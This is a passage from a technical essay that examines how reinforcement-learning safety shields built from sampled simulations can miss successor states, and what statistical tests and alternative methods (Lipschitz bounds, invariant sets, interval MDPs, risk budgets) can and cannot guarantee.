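*Shielded AI for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, 2022), a master's thesis that preceded the study, compared shields made with 16 and 256 sample points per cell on a grid of 520,000 cells. The shields differed in 88 cells, and the 256-point shield was more restrictive. This suggests that the 16-point shield permits some actions that a complete model would forbid. In the 2023 test, a 16-point shield with cells of the same width had no safety violations in a million episodes. If it had similar errors, the random agent either never reached them or reached them without violating safety.

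### A converter that lost its shield

For the voltage converter, on a grid with cells 0.05 wide, the shield built from two sampled points per dimension passed all its tests. With three or four points per dimension, the start state was no longer in the winning region, so there was no shield to test.

If the simulator is sound, the three-point model records only real successors, so the exact model's winning region is no larger than the three-point model's and also excludes the start state. The two-point model included the start state in its winning region only because it was missing some real successors, which a million safe episodes did not reveal.

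However, the converter may well be safe, because a start state can be losing on a coarse grid even when a safe strategy exists, as in the cart's cell C. On grids with cells 0.02 and 0.01 wide, the start state was winning with two, three and four points. This suggests that the coarse cells caused the loss, but does not prove it, because these models are sampled too. Even the two-point shield may be safe in practice, since its omissions may be harmless.

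For the ball at a width of 0.02, JuliaReach could not show that a safe strategy exists, but sampling with four or more points produced a shield that passed the test. Brorholt and colleagues suggest that JuliaReach's overestimates may be the reason. Missed successors could also explain the difference, and a shield could pass the test under either explanation.

### What do a million safe episodes prove?

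Let p be the probability that an episode contains a violation. If the episodes are independent, N of them are all safe with probability (1−p)^N. The one-sided 99 per cent upper bound is the value of p for which this probability is 1 per cent:

p = 1 − 0.01^(1/N) ≈ 4.6/N.

This is the earlier calculation for finding a particular successor, applied to whole episodes instead of single steps. For a million episodes, the bound is 4.6 · 10⁻⁶ per episode.

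The table applies the bound to longer periods of operation, treated as a sequence of 120-second episodes like those of the bouncing ball.

| Episodes without failure | Upper bound per episode | Largest possible risk in a day | Largest possible risk in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.46% | 96% | over 99.99% |
| 10,000 | 0.046% | 28% | over 99.99% |
| 1 million | 0.00046% | 0.33% | 70% |
| 120 million | 0.0000038% | 0.003% | 1% |

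After a million episodes of this length, or 3.8 years of simulated time, the chance of a failure in a single year could still be as high as 70 per cent. Reducing this upper limit to 1 per cent would take about 460 simulated years of testing without a failure.

Brorholt and colleagues report the converter's running cost per 120 microseconds. If the test episodes were equally short, a million of them would cover only two minutes of operation, and the result would be compatible with a 90 per cent chance of failure within one minute.

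The interval reported for the bouncing ball is narrower than a million episodes can support. The paper reports, with 99 per cent confidence, that the probability of a safe episode is between 99.9999 and 100 per cent. Showing that the probability of an unsafe episode is at most one in a million would take 4.6 million episodes without failure, and even a bound that rounds to 99.9999 per cent would take about three million. A million episodes give only 63 per cent confidence in the printed figure. For the other systems the paper reports 99.9995 per cent, which matches a million episodes. Either the team ran more episodes for the ball than the paper states, or the figure is wrong. If the team ran a million, the 23 per cent yearly risk calculated earlier from the printed figure should be 70 per cent.

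Each interval also applies to only one shield. For 99 per cent confidence in all 20 shields that passed, the union bound raises the limit to 7.6 · 10⁻⁶ per episode. The increase is small for the same reason that a smaller δ requires few extra samples.

### What later work adds

In 2024, Brorholt and colleagues focused on reducing computation. Describing the ball by its energy reduced the grid to 650 cells and the computation time from 19 minutes to 1.3 seconds. For a satellite that has to avoid obstacles, using polar coordinates reduced the grid from 176,400 cells to 27,300 and the time from 2 minutes 41 seconds to 10 seconds. Their proof that such a shield is safe for the original system assumes that successor states are computed exactly, but the implementation samples them.

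The paper reports the rewards agents earned over 1,000 episodes but not the number of safety violations. Agents with the transformed shields earned the highest rewards in all three case studies. This is weak evidence about safety, because a shield that wrongly permits an action also gives the agent more ways to earn rewards.

A separate reason to expect fewer missed successors on the energy grid is that all states of a cell shift by the same amount in free flight. The ball's energy stays constant, and its velocity changes by 0.98 metres per second in each step. The shifted cell can therefore overlap at most two cells of the grid. If the outermost sample points lie at the edges of the cell, sampling finds both, except possibly for a sliver at the border. Sampling can miss other successors only in steps with a hit or a bounce. The change of coordinates can thus make the list of successors more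 complete even with far fewer samples.

In 2025, Brorholt and colleagues again counted violations, this time with UPPAAL COSHY. They tested shields for the ball, a converter, a random walk and a water tank in 10,000 runs each and found no unsafe run. The caption of their results table calls the shields "at least 99.47% safe", probably a misprint for 99.947%, the lower bound that 10,000 safe runs support. The water tank is an easy case because it is deterministic and has a discrete state space, divided into only 168 cells. If each cell holds a single state, simulating each action once per cell finds every successor, so the sampled model is complete.

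The converter and the random walk are harder because the outcomes of their actions vary a lot. The team simulated each sample point 20 times. An outcome with a 1 per cent probability from a given point has an 82 per cent chance of not appearing in those 20 simulations, although it may appear in simulations from neighbouring points.

The tool also has two sources of error that more simulations would not remove. Users can leave variables out of the grid to save memory, and the tool then fixes them at their initial values. If an omitted variable affects safety, the shield may be unsound. Users also decide how the tool treats states outside the grid. The ball shield in the main example treats all of them as safe without simulating them. This seems reasonable for a ball that is in danger only when it has too little energy, but the user assumes it, and the sampling does not establish it.

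In the group's latest paper, *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) instead assume that the list of possible transitions is known and estimate only their probabilities while the agent learns. Their model therefore includes every possible successor, so the experiments provide no evidence about the effects of missing any.

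### Testing a controller and certifying a model

One of the two 2023 tests ran episodes, which tests a particular agent together with its shield. The other compared single steps, which tests the abstraction regardless of which agent later uses it.

| | Single random steps | Whole episodes |
|---|---|---|
| States come from | a uniform distribution | the runs of one agent |
| Harmless omissions | count as errors | do not count |
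| Errors that build up over several steps | not covered | covered up to the end of the episode |
| After the agent changes | still valid | no longer valid |

If the simulator is accurate, an episode test can reveal any kind of mistake, including a badly chosen variable or a wrong assumption about the edge of the grid. But its bound of 4.6 · 10⁻⁶ applies only to the tested agent, starting states and episode length. If the engineers replace or retrain the agent, they have to repeat the test.

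A random agent is a poor stand-in for all other agents. Suppose a run reaches a gap only after 30 particular choices in a row, each between two permitted actions. A random agent makes these choices about once in a billion attempts, while a trained agent may make them every time.

In the bouncing-ball example, the shield has to intervene when the ball has little energy, and every successful hit adds energy. A random agent tries to hit the ball in half of all steps, so it probably spends much of its time far from the edge of the winning region. It did find the gap in the coarsest model, but an agent that tries to hit the ball less often would challenge the shield more. Brorholt's 2022 thesis includes an agent that never chooses to hit the ball, which leaves every hit to the shield, about 69 per 120-second run. The thesis reports no violations for this agent or any other shielded agent. Without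 a shield, even agents trained with the highest penalty let the ball come to rest 6 to 12 times per 1,000 runs. Each evaluation used 1,000 runs, which is enough to detect a failure rate of this size but not a rate of one in a million.

*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) describes a stricter experiment on a small grid whose true transition probabilities are known. For each amount of data, the researchers drew 100 independent datasets, built a new shield from each and calculated its exact risk under the worst possible agent. This checks both probabilities in a certificate. The risk refers to what happens after the data are drawn. The confidence refers to repeated draws of the data, so testing a single shield cannot check it, however long the test runs.

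In that experiment, the worst-case risk rose from 0.002 to 0.008 as the amount of data grew. The method forbids actions whose risk is still uncertain, so it permits more actions as data accumulates. A sampled abstraction, by contrast, treats unsampled successors as impossible, so its shield usually becomes more restrictive with more data. The 88 cells of the ball and the lost shield of the converter are examples of this.

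### Why do the shields do so well?

Brorholt and colleagues credit accurate sampling and an abstraction that tolerates small errors.

The ball results support the case for accurate sampling. Sampling more points brought the model closer to the simulator, and the only shield that failed was one with the fewest points. But the team had no rule for choosing n other than testing the result. A more accurate model also does not always produce a better shield, and for the converter at a width of 0.05, it produced no shield.

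Sampled shields can plausibly tolerate small errors when the system moves smoothly. States in the same cell then stay close together during a step, so a successor cell that sampling misses usually borders one that it found. Such errors therefore matter mainly at the edge of the winning region, where one of these cells may be winning and the other losing. This fits the close agreement with JuliaReach and the small number of cells that changed between 16 and 256 sample points. The argument is weaker for systems with bounces or switches, which can send neighbouring states to distant cells.

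The converter example also shows that robustness depends on the grid. Adding one point per dimension removed the start state from the winning region when cells were 0.05 wide, but did not change whether it was in the region when cells were 0.02 wide.

In the thesis, Brorholt hoped that the caution built into the grid would make up for missed successors. It can hide an omission when both affect the same decision, but engineers cannot rely on this, because caution in one cell does not restore a successor missing from another. In the river example, forbidding more actions in the harbour would not have kept the boat from going over the weir.

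## What would support a stronger guarantee?

The impossibility theorems apply to learners who know nothing about the transition probabilities and see the system only through samples. Any stronger guarantee therefore requires engineers to know something about the system in advance. Depending on what they know, they can either drop ε and guarantee sure safety, or keep ε as a bound on the risk of a whole run instead of a single step.

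### A known smallest probability

Suppose the engineers know a number p_min such that every real successor of every cell and action has a measure of at least p_min. The earlier union bound over all successors of measure ε or more then covers every successor, with p_min in place of ε. For m cell-action pairs, N samples per pair find every successor on the grid with confidence 1−δ if

N ≥ ln(m / (p_min · δ)) / p_min.

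The abstraction is then complete and Theorem 1 applies. The engineers can say with confidence 1−δ that the shielded agent is surely safe from every state in the winning region. This guarantee has no ε and no time horizon.

For the grid with 1.8 million cell-action pairs, p_min = 0.01 and δ = 0.01 require about 2,360 samples per pair, or 4.3 billion simulations in total. Lowering p_min to 10⁻⁶ raises this to 33 million samples per pair.

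Perez and colleagues list several learning algorithms that ask the user for the smallest positive transition probability. They also show how little this number may help a learner that can only watch runs from a fixed start. In a Markov chain with n states, a run reveals its long-term behaviour with probability at least 1−η within

2n · ln(η/2) / ln(1 − p_min^n)

steps. For ten states, p_min = 0.1 and η = 0.01, this is about a trillion steps, because the proof allows for a run that has to make ten unlikely moves in a row. Engineers who build an abstraction avoid this problem, since they can start the simulator in any cell they like.

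The difficulty is finding p_min, the smallest positive measure of any successor. It always exists, because a finite grid has finitely many successors, but it may be tiny. Suppose a square cell is 1 wide and an action moves every state 0.001 to the right and 0.001 up. Nearly all states stay in the cell, and about two in a thousand cross into the cell on the right or the cell above. Only the states in the top right corner, a millionth of the cell, reach the diagonal neighbour. Finding that successor with 99 per cent confidence takes 4.6 million samples. In six dimensions, the corresponding corner would have measure 10⁻¹⁸. A grid with hundreds of thousands of cells is likely to have some successor that is reached from only a very small part of a cell, and samples can't show how small that part is. Calculating its size requires the equations of motion, which would often be enough to compute the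 successors directly.

The assumption is realistic when people designed the randomness, for example when a simulator draws one of six equally likely faults. It also holds, with p_min equal to 1, for a deterministic system with a single state per cell, which may be the case in the water-tank test.

If p_min is a lower bound only on the probability of successors with positive measure, the samples may still miss successors with measure zero, and the guarantee weakens to almost-sure safety at most.

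### Covering the space between the samples

Engineers may instead know how fast outcomes can change from one state to the next. Let f(x) be the state that follows x under some action. A Lipschitz constant L guarantees that

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L · |x − y|

for all states x and y. If every state of the cell lies within a distance r of a sample point, its outcome lies within Lr of that point's outcome. So instead of recording only the cell where each simulation ends, the engineer records every cell within Lr of the end point. The list is then complete, although it may contain spurious successors.

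For example, suppose a line is divided into cells A (0 to 1), B (1 to 2), C (2 to 3) and so on, and let f(x) = 0.8x − 0.35. The engineer can simulate f but knows only that L is at most 2. States that start in C end between 1.25 and 2.05, so the real successors of C are B and C. The engineer divides C into n equal parts and simulates the midpoint of each, so r = 1/(2n).

| n | Simulations end at | Successors without enlargement | Lr | Successors with enlargement |
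|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.45, 1.85 | B | 0.5 | A, B, C |
| 4 | 1.35, 1.55, 1.75, 1.95 | B | 0.25 | B, C |

Both models need enlargement to include C, which only the top sixteenth of the cell can reach. Enlargement also adds the spurious successor A to the two-point model, but not to the four-point model. More samples therefore make the shield less restrictive, whereas in an ordinary sampled abstraction they usually make it more restrictive.

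On a grid with equal cells, the margin Lr is at most one cell width whenever L is at most 2n, where n is the number of sample points per dimension. With four points per dimension and L up to 8, it is therefore enough to add all neighbours of each cell found, including diagonal ones. This protects against clipped corners, but it may add so many spurious successors that the winning region becomes small or empty.

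If L is correct, the resulting guarantee is sure safety from every state in the winning region, without any confidence level. The engineer can treat a random disturbance as an extra dimension if it has known limits. In k dimensions, the method still needs n^k points per cell and action.

In their survey, Samari and colleagues treat Lipschitz continuity as one of three sources of data-driven guarantees, alongside statistics and structural properties such as monotonicity. In one dimension, monotonicity means that a higher starting state never leads to a lower outcome. The function above is monotone, so an engineer who knew this would need to simulate only the two ends of the cell. They lead to 1.25 and 2.05, and all other outcomes from the cell lie in between.

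Hybrid systems often have no finite Lipschitz constant. On the cart's track, "left" takes a cart from 2.449 to 1.649, but a cart at 2.451 is on the ice and slides to 3.451. The starting points are 0.002 apart and the outcomes 1.802, and this ratio grows without limit as the starting points approach the edge of the ice from opposite sides. Engineers who know where such jumps occur can divide the cell there and use a separate constant on each side, but for the cart they would already have to know about the ice.

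Estimating L from data does not solve this, because the method needs an upper bound on L and the steepest slope between any two samples is only a lower bound. Coppola and colleagues (2024) mention one method that assumes known Lipschitz constants and another that estimates a growth rate from samples. Only a known constant removes ε, since an estimate can be wrong where the samples have missed something.

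### Sampling for as long as the system needs

If whole runs are sampled instead of single steps, the bound still contains ε, but it covers a whole run. Coppola and colleagues built models this way in 2022 for deterministic systems without a choice of actions. They start the system in random states, record which cells each run visits, and cut the record into short overlapping windows. With windows of length two, a run through A, B, B and C yields AB, BB and BC. Each window becomes a state of the finite model, and one window may follow another if its start matches the other's end. If a new run contains only windows that have already appeared, the model can reproduce the whole run.

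The certificate bounds the probability that a new run of the same length contains an unseen window, so it no longer matters that the distribution of states changes from step to step.

One test in the paper uses a Q-learning agent, which learns by trial and error how good each action is. The agent must reach a target area on a 10 × 10 map without hitting obstacles. From 10,000 runs of length 40, the team obtained ε = 0.00406 with confidence 1 − 10⁻¹². Every run that the model allows reaches the target safely, so the real agent does so within 40 steps with probability at least 99.59 per cent. If 0.00406 had been a bound for each step instead of the whole run, the risk over 40 steps could have been as high as 15 per cent.

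Extending the guarantee to infinite time requires knowing how long a run can go on before it shows something new. A simple example is the system that halves a number until it falls to λ and then jumps. For λ = 0.01, each kind of window that a run will ever show starts within the first seven steps, so nine states are enough to include all of a run's windows of length two. From 10,000 runs of this length, Coppola and colleagues obtained ε = 0.00347. With confidence 1 − 10⁻¹², the probability that a run from a new random start ever shows unseen behaviour is at most ε.

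Shorter samples require a correction factor. The paper shows this for a two-dimensional linear system whose runs all spiral towards a point in the middle cell. According to the paper, every run has settled in that cell after nine steps and produces nothing new after that. The sampled runs have only four states, so they cover windows that start within the first two steps.

Each step of the system shrinks areas to a third, so going back one step makes a set of states up to three times as large. Over the remaining seven steps, the set of starting states that lead to an unseen window within nine steps can grow to 3⁷ = 2,187 times the size of the set of those that lead to one within two steps. The paper multiplies its bound by this factor, which raises it from 7.45 · 10⁻⁹ to 1.62 · 10⁻⁵.

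The factor of 2,187 is correct, but the first figure is far too small for the stated data. Behaviour with measure 0.0028 has a 10⁻¹² probability of staying unseen in 10,000 runs, so no method can certify a bound below 0.0028 at the stated confidence. Multiplying 0.0028 by 2,187 gives a bound above 1, which guarantees nothing. Runs of eleven states would be better, because they cover all nine steps and need no factor.

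This approach certifies only one agent, which is its main weakness for a shield. Engineers can treat the agent, the shield and the physics as a single system and sample its runs, but they have to repeat the sampling whenever they retrain the agent. To cover every possible agent, they have to multiply the bound by the number of action sequences, as Coppola and colleagues did in 2024. With two actions and 40 steps, there are about 10¹² sequences. The bound also requires runs to start from the same distribution as the samples.

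### Carrying the uncertainty into the model

A sampled abstraction records whether a successor appeared but not how often. An interval Markov decision process uses this frequency to set a lower and an upper limit on the transition probability for each cell, action and successor. The solver then assumes the worst probabilities within these limits to bound the risk of the whole run.

Badings, Romao and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Control for Dynamical Systems With Non-Gaussian Noise via Formal Abstractions*, construct such a model for linear systems with known equations of motion and random noise of unknown distribution. The task is to reach a goal while avoiding unsafe regions. The construction works as follows:

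1. Divide the state space into regions and choose a target point for each action, usually the centre of a region.
2. Allow an action in a region only if, from every state there, some control input would take the system exactly to the target point if there were no noise.
3. Draw N samples of the noise and add each to the target point. Count how many of the results land in each region.
4. Turn each count into an interval that contains the true probability with a chosen confidence.
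5. Compute the policy with the best worst-case probability of success.

The second step also solves the problem of the visiting distribution. The controller steers the system to the same target from anywhere in its region, so the next state is always the target plus noise. The noise has the same distribution in operation as in the samples, and the agent cannot influence it. This construction needs strong control over the system. For a drone with only one control input, Badings and colleagues combine two time steps into one, because a single input cannot set both position and velocity in one step.

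By the union bound, all intervals are simultaneously correct with confidence 1−δ. The bound on the run then holds with the same confidence, even over an infinite horizon. If the worst-case probability of success is too low but the best-case probability is high enough, the algorithm draws more samples. If even the best-case probability is too low, it stops, because more data would not help.

Missed successors are also a problem in the fourth step. If no sample lands in a region, Badings and colleagues set its probability to zero. With noise that can take any value, such as Gaussian noise, the true probability is never zero. Setting it to zero also contradicts their own theorem about the intervals, which gives an upper limit above zero. For a model with 1,000 regions, 1,000 actions and an overall δ of 0.01, the upper limit for a region without samples is 0.0028 when 10,000 noise samples are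 used. If that region is unsafe, a risk of this size at every step would add up to 50 per cent after about 245 steps. The corrected intervals can therefore support a useful guarantee only if the system reaches its goal quickly.

Permanently excluding a successor requires a reason other than its absence from the samples. Reed and Lahijanian (2024), in *Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics*, build a shield for systems with unknown equations of motion on two such reasons. They assume that the noise has a known maximum size, and that the motion is smooth, with a known limit on how complicated it can be. They combine a neural network with a Gaussian process, a statistical model trained on data that predicts the next state with a margin of error. The intervals account for prediction error, noise and cell size, so a region that no data point has reached still counts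 as a possible successor if it lies within the margin.

The shield starts by permitting every action. The algorithm calculates the highest risk any agent could face under the current shield, removes the actions whose risk exceeds a threshold, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. If every action in a state exceeds the threshold, the shield keeps the least risky one and the state counts as unverified. The threshold applies to the whole run because the calculation assumes the agent will later make the riskiest permitted choices. In the earlier example, where four risks of 10 per cent combined to give 34 per cent, the calculation assumed the safest later choices instead.

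Reed and Lahijanian tested shields with a threshold of 5 per cent for a two-dimensional system, starting from a million random states. All runs stayed safe for 1,000 steps. Building each finite model took about 16 minutes, and computing the shield took less than a second.

An Earth observation satellite, modelled in six dimensions, was much harder to shield. The finite model had 51,450 states and took 17 hours to build. When the team required safety for all time, the algorithm found no safe action in any state. They suspect that the six chosen quantities do not describe the satellite well enough. For example, they include the speed of its reaction wheels but not the direction of spin. The team then required safety only for the next two one-minute steps, which the shield could guarantee in 59.6 per cent of the states. In simulations of 1,000 satellites that chose their actions at random, all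 shielded satellites survived ten orbits and all unshielded ones failed. This is good evidence that the shield works, but the two-minute guarantee does not explain why the satellites survived for ten orbits.

The formula for the intervals adds to every transition a small probability that the margin of error is wrong. Over an unlimited run, even a tiny risk at every step would make failure certain. A guarantee for all time therefore needs either a margin that cannot be wrong or a confidence level that is counted only once, as in the union bound of Badings and colleagues.

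### Sampling only the way to a safe region

Once a run enters a set that it never leaves, the risk stops growing. *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (Wu, Ong and Xue, 2026) uses this idea in a method that links long-run safety to robust invariant sets. The method requires known equations of motion and a known range of disturbances, but not the probabilities of the disturbances.

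The method first computes a robust invariant set from the equations alone, so a system that starts in the set is surely safe. It uses samples only to certify that the system can reach the set from outside.

For this second part, the method looks for a function h of the state that is positive only at safe states and has an upper limit H outside the invariant set. Until the run reaches the set, h should grow by at least a factor γ > 1 at every step. Since h cannot exceed H, a run that starts with h = b must arrive within

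K = ⌊log_γ(H/b)⌋ + 1

steps, where the brackets mean rounding down. The method draws M disturbances and chooses an h that grows as required from every state outside the set under each of them. A new disturbance then breaks the rule with probability at most ε, with confidence 1−δ, if

M ≥ (2/ε) · (ln(1/δ) + m),

where m is the number of adjustable coefficients in h. For ε = 0.03, δ = 0.001 and m = 16, about 1,530 samples are enough.

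The bound holds for every certified state outside the invariant set, whichever of them the run visits. With confidence 1−δ, a run from a certified starting state therefore stays safe forever with probability at least (1−ε)^K, where K is the number of steps to the invariant set, not the whole running time.

In one example, the safe region is a disc of radius 1. At every step, a random disturbance d between −1 and 1 multiplies the distance r from the centre by the absolute value of 0.5 + (0.4 + r²)d. In the worst case, this factor is 0.9 + r², so the distance cannot grow if r² is at most 0.1. The largest robust invariant set is therefore a smaller disc with 10 per cent of the area. But d is usually within 0.15 of zero, so most steps roughly halve the distance, and starting states well outside the smaller disc are also fairly safe.

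With ε = 0.03, Wu, Ong and Xue certified 87 per cent of the disc in three minutes. Within this area, the guarantee is 97 per cent for a start with K = 1 but only 63 per cent for one with K = 15. The guarantee was at least 80 per cent on 43 per cent of the disc, averaged over three repetitions. A run that starts at distance 0.45 from the centre stays safe for ever with probability at least 94 per cent. An earlier method bounds the risk of each step without using an invariant set, and its guarantee falls towards zero after 100 steps.

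The invariant set does not have to be the largest possible. In a model of two interacting species, the method certified 94 per cent of the safe region with an invariant set covering 66 per cent of that region, and 89 per cent with a set covering only 12 per cent. But a smaller set is harder to reach, which can increase K and weaken the guarantee.

The method's main drawback is how much knowledge it requires. The equations must be continuous, and the team's implementation works only for polynomials, so it does not cover a bouncing ball or a cart on ice. If no robust invariant set exists, there is nothing for the method to find. None of the examples includes an agent that chooses actions.

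### Checking the way back at every step

A recovery shield uses an invariant set while letting the agent choose its actions. Engineers supply a simple backup controller and a set of safe states that the system never leaves under this controller. The agent may leave the set as long as the backup controller can bring the system back.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) describes a shield that makes this check before every action. The shield uses a Gaussian process, trained on the agent's own experience, to predict what happens if the agent takes its chosen action and the backup controller then takes over for a fixed number of steps. Around each predicted state, it computes an ellipsoid that should contain the real state with high probability. It permits the action if all the ellipsoids lie within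 the safe states and the last one lies within the invariant set. Otherwise the backup controller acts, following a route that an earlier check approved.

The check starts from the system's actual state, not from a grid cell, so no successors can go missing between sample points. If the prediction at step t fails with probability at most εₜ, the union bound limits the risk of the whole run to the sum of all εₜ. For 1,000 steps with εₜ = 10⁻⁴, the agent stays safe with probability at least 90 per cent. For an unlimited run, the tolerance has to shrink over time. Goodall and Belardinelli suggest

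εₜ = ε / ((t+1)² · π²),

whose sum stays below ε. In this way, a shield can meet the condition from the earlier discussion of hazards, that they must have a finite sum.

Smaller tolerances soon require extreme accuracy. With ε = 0.01 and ten steps per second, the shield may allow an error probability of only about 8 · 10⁻¹³ after an hour. For a normal distribution, this corresponds to about seven standard deviations. This is easy to calculate, but it assumes that the prediction errors are almost exactly normal even that far from the mean, which no realistic amount of data could confirm. Simulation would avoid this assumption, but at a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ and 99 per cent confidence, it would take about 46,000 runs for each decision.

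The guarantee also requires a well-calibrated model, which an agent lacks at the start of training. Goodall and Belardinelli observed safety violations early on, but by the end of training the shielded agent was safe in every evaluation run of all ten tasks, which included balancing a pole and steering around obstacles.

The hardest task was Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot with an 11-dimensional state. It also never fell, but the invariant set was so small that the shield overrode the trained agent at every step and the backup controller chose every action. Goodall and Belardinelli regard finding larger invariant sets for such systems as an open problem.

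## Why are sampled shields sometimes called provably safe?

The description comes from shields that are provably safe. Theorem 1 rules out every violation for a shield computed from a complete abstraction, and researchers call such shields "correct by construction" or "correct by design". A sampled shield is computed by the same procedure but with a sampled list of successors, so people can easily apply the same description to it even though it lacks the guarantee.

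### How the description carries over

In the abstract of their 2023 paper, Brorholt and colleagues describe a shield as "correct by design", then propose building "a shield" from samples, using what they call the barbaric method. They use the same word for both kinds of shield, but they write in the abstract that "hard safety guarantees are out of reach" and in the introduction that the sampled shield is "not guaranteed to be safe in general". They claim that the resulting controllers are "statistically safe", which refers to the test episodes.

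A hurried reader could still get a stronger impression from the related work section, where the team contrasts its approach with methods that explore without a model and "without any guarantees". The team says that a model makes it possible "to safely synthesize a shield just from simulations". The synthesis is safe because simulations can't break anything real, but that doesn't make the finished shield safe.

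Researchers can also drop qualifications when they summarise each other's work. Peper and colleagues credit three earlier methods, including one by Devonport and colleagues and one by Coppola and colleagues, with "probabilistic guarantees on model correctness". This sounds as if the model were correct with probability 1−δ. The Devonport and Coppola teams only bound, with confidence 1−δ, the probability that a new random step or run shows behaviour missing from the model.

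### A conservative workflow with a sampled step

Peper and colleagues call their workflow "conservative-by-construction". Their definition of a conservative model is the same as our definition of a complete abstraction. The workflow offers three interchangeable ways to find successors. Engineers can draw a box around all outcomes of a cell, draw a tighter polytope around them, or sample them. The box and the polytope may add spurious successors but cannot omit real ones. Peper and colleagues acknowledge that sampling can omit real successors, so a sampled model may not be conservative.

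A later section nevertheless treats the three methods alike. It says that guarantees carry over to the real system if engineers approximate it well, "either through over-approximation or sampling", but this is true only of over-approximation.

The paper also gives a formula for the probability that N samples find every transition, which would justify the word "conservative" at a stated confidence. But the formula requires the true probability of each transition, so in practice Peper and colleagues use the missing-mass certificate instead, which allows missed transitions.

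Their experiments could have shown whether such omissions matter. For each cell, a model checker examines every path through the finite model to decide whether all runs from that cell meet the specification. A separate, denser analysis determines which cells are presumed to be truly safe. The table gives the average number of successors per cell, followed by the share of those presumed safe cells that the model checker verified.

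| System | Box | Polytope | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial system | 4.07; 93.1% | 3.64; 94.1% | 3.27; 94.2% |
| Mountain car | 4.64; 83.6% | 4.37; 89.1% | 3.77; 90.0% |
| Unicycle | 9.62; 21.7% | 8.72; 22.0% | 6.68; 27.1% |

Sampling has the highest share in every row, and Peper and colleagues conclude that it gives better verification outcomes. However, they do not report how many unsafe cells the model checker wrongly verified. This count would reveal harmful omissions, and they could have computed it from the same data.

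The share of safe cells verified cannot reveal unsafe cells that were wrongly verified, because it counts only safe cells. Suppose 6,000 of 10,000 cells are safe. A model that verifies 5,400 of them and 300 unsafe cells scores 90 per cent, while one that verifies 5,340 safe cells and no unsafe ones scores 89 per cent. A program that declared every cell safe would score 100 per cent. As long as every cell keeps a successor, deleting a transition cannot lower the score, because it leaves fewer paths on which the specification could fail.

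Peper and colleagues attribute the shorter successor lists to the absence of spurious transitions, but missed successors would shorten them too. The artificial system is a useful check because its motion is linear, so the polytope is exactly the set of outcomes, and its only spurious successors should be cells that this set touches at the border. The sampled lists are still 10 per cent shorter. The published figures are not enough to tell whether border cases explain the whole gap or the samples missed real successors.

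### Strict at every decision, unsafe overall

Shields that limit the risk of each decision have a similar problem, even when their model is complete, because the permitted risks accumulate. In the earlier example, four permitted risks of 10 per cent combined to make a risk of 34 per cent. A classical shield can check one decision at a time because it allows no risk at all.

Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, a doctoral thesis at Graz University of Technology, describes a process where this effect has no limit. In the start state, the agent can stay or leave. We can fill in the numbers as follows:

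- Staying leads to a violation with probability 0.01 and otherwise back to the start state.
- Leaving leads to a violation with probability 0.001 and otherwise to a state that is safe for ever.

The shield permits an action if the best possible chance of remaining safe after it is at least λ times the best chance before it. Let λ be 0.99, which looks strict. Before the decision, the best chance is 0.999, because the agent can leave at once. If it stays first and then leaves, the chance is 0.99 × 0.999, which is exactly λ times the best chance before the decision, so the shield permits staying.

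The same comparison comes out the same way on every visit. Each time, the shield assumes that the agent will leave at the next opportunity, but nothing makes it do so. If the agent stays with probability p on each visit, its total risk is

1 − (1−p) · 0.999 / (1 − 0.99p).

| Probability of staying on each visit | Total risk of a violation |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 8.3% |
| 0.99 | 50% |
| 0.999 | 91% |
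| 1 | 100% |

The shield permits all five agents. Raising λ doesn't remove the problem, since for any λ below 1 the same thing happens in a process where staying carries a small enough risk. An absolute limit also fails, because a shield that requires a 98 per cent chance of remaining safe after each action would still permit staying every time.

In the thesis, Cano Córdoba proves that both classical and probabilistic shields are correct by construction. The proofs are sound, but they use "correct" in different senses. A correct classical shield keeps the system in the safe states, while a correct probabilistic shield ensures only that each decision passes the comparison with λ, so a run that ends in a violation can still count as correct. Cano Córdoba states that this local property gives no global guarantee.

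Heck and colleagues prove a related result for a rule that compares risks instead of chances of staying safe. The rule permits an action if its risk is at most a fixed multiple of the smallest possible risk. For any multiple above one and any limit on total risk strictly between 0 and 1, there is a process where the shield permits an action that breaks the limit whatever the agent does next. For example, suppose the limit is 10 per cent and the multiple is two. If the safest action has a risk of 10 per cent and another has 14 per cent, the shield permits both.

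In their experiments with a model of a battery-powered device, a local shield set to 1 per cent permitted practically all of a greedy agent's choices. The agent reached a bad state with probability 48 per cent, the same as without a shield. Another of the team's shields, which calculates the worst total risk before it permits anything new, kept that probability at 1 per cent and still allowed 79 per cent of the agent's choices.

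A shield can't simply permit everything that keeps the total risk below the limit, as an example from Heck and colleagues shows. A coin toss sends the agent to one of two states, and in each it can pick a harmless action or one that certainly causes a violation. The limit is 50 per cent. An agent that picks the harmful action in only one of the states meets the limit, while an agent that picks it in both always causes a violation. The shield observes only the state that the coin has chosen. Permitting the harmful action in both states is unsafe, but blocking it in either one overrules some agent that would have met the limit.

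Proofs that individual shields are safe don't always show that switching between them is safe, either. Suppose the shield starts out blocking both harmful actions and updates itself during the run. When the agent reaches one of the two states, the shield permits the harmful action there, after checking that it would still block the one in the other state. Each shield is safe on its own, but an agent that picks the harmful action in whichever state it reaches fails with certainty, because the shield permits that action after the coin toss.

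### A shield that does bound the total risk

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the probabilistic shield introduced in 2020 had no formal guarantee for the agent's policy. Their own shield has such a guarantee and gives the agent an initial risk budget, such as 5 per cent. The agent carries the remaining budget from state to state.

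Before each step, the agent assigns a risk budget to each possible next state. The average of these budgets, weighted by the probability of reaching each state, may not exceed the current budget. Each state's budget must also be at least the smallest risk achievable from that state, which is 1 for an unsafe state. Since the average budget never grows, the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state cannot exceed the initial budget. This bound holds for runs of unlimited length and during training.

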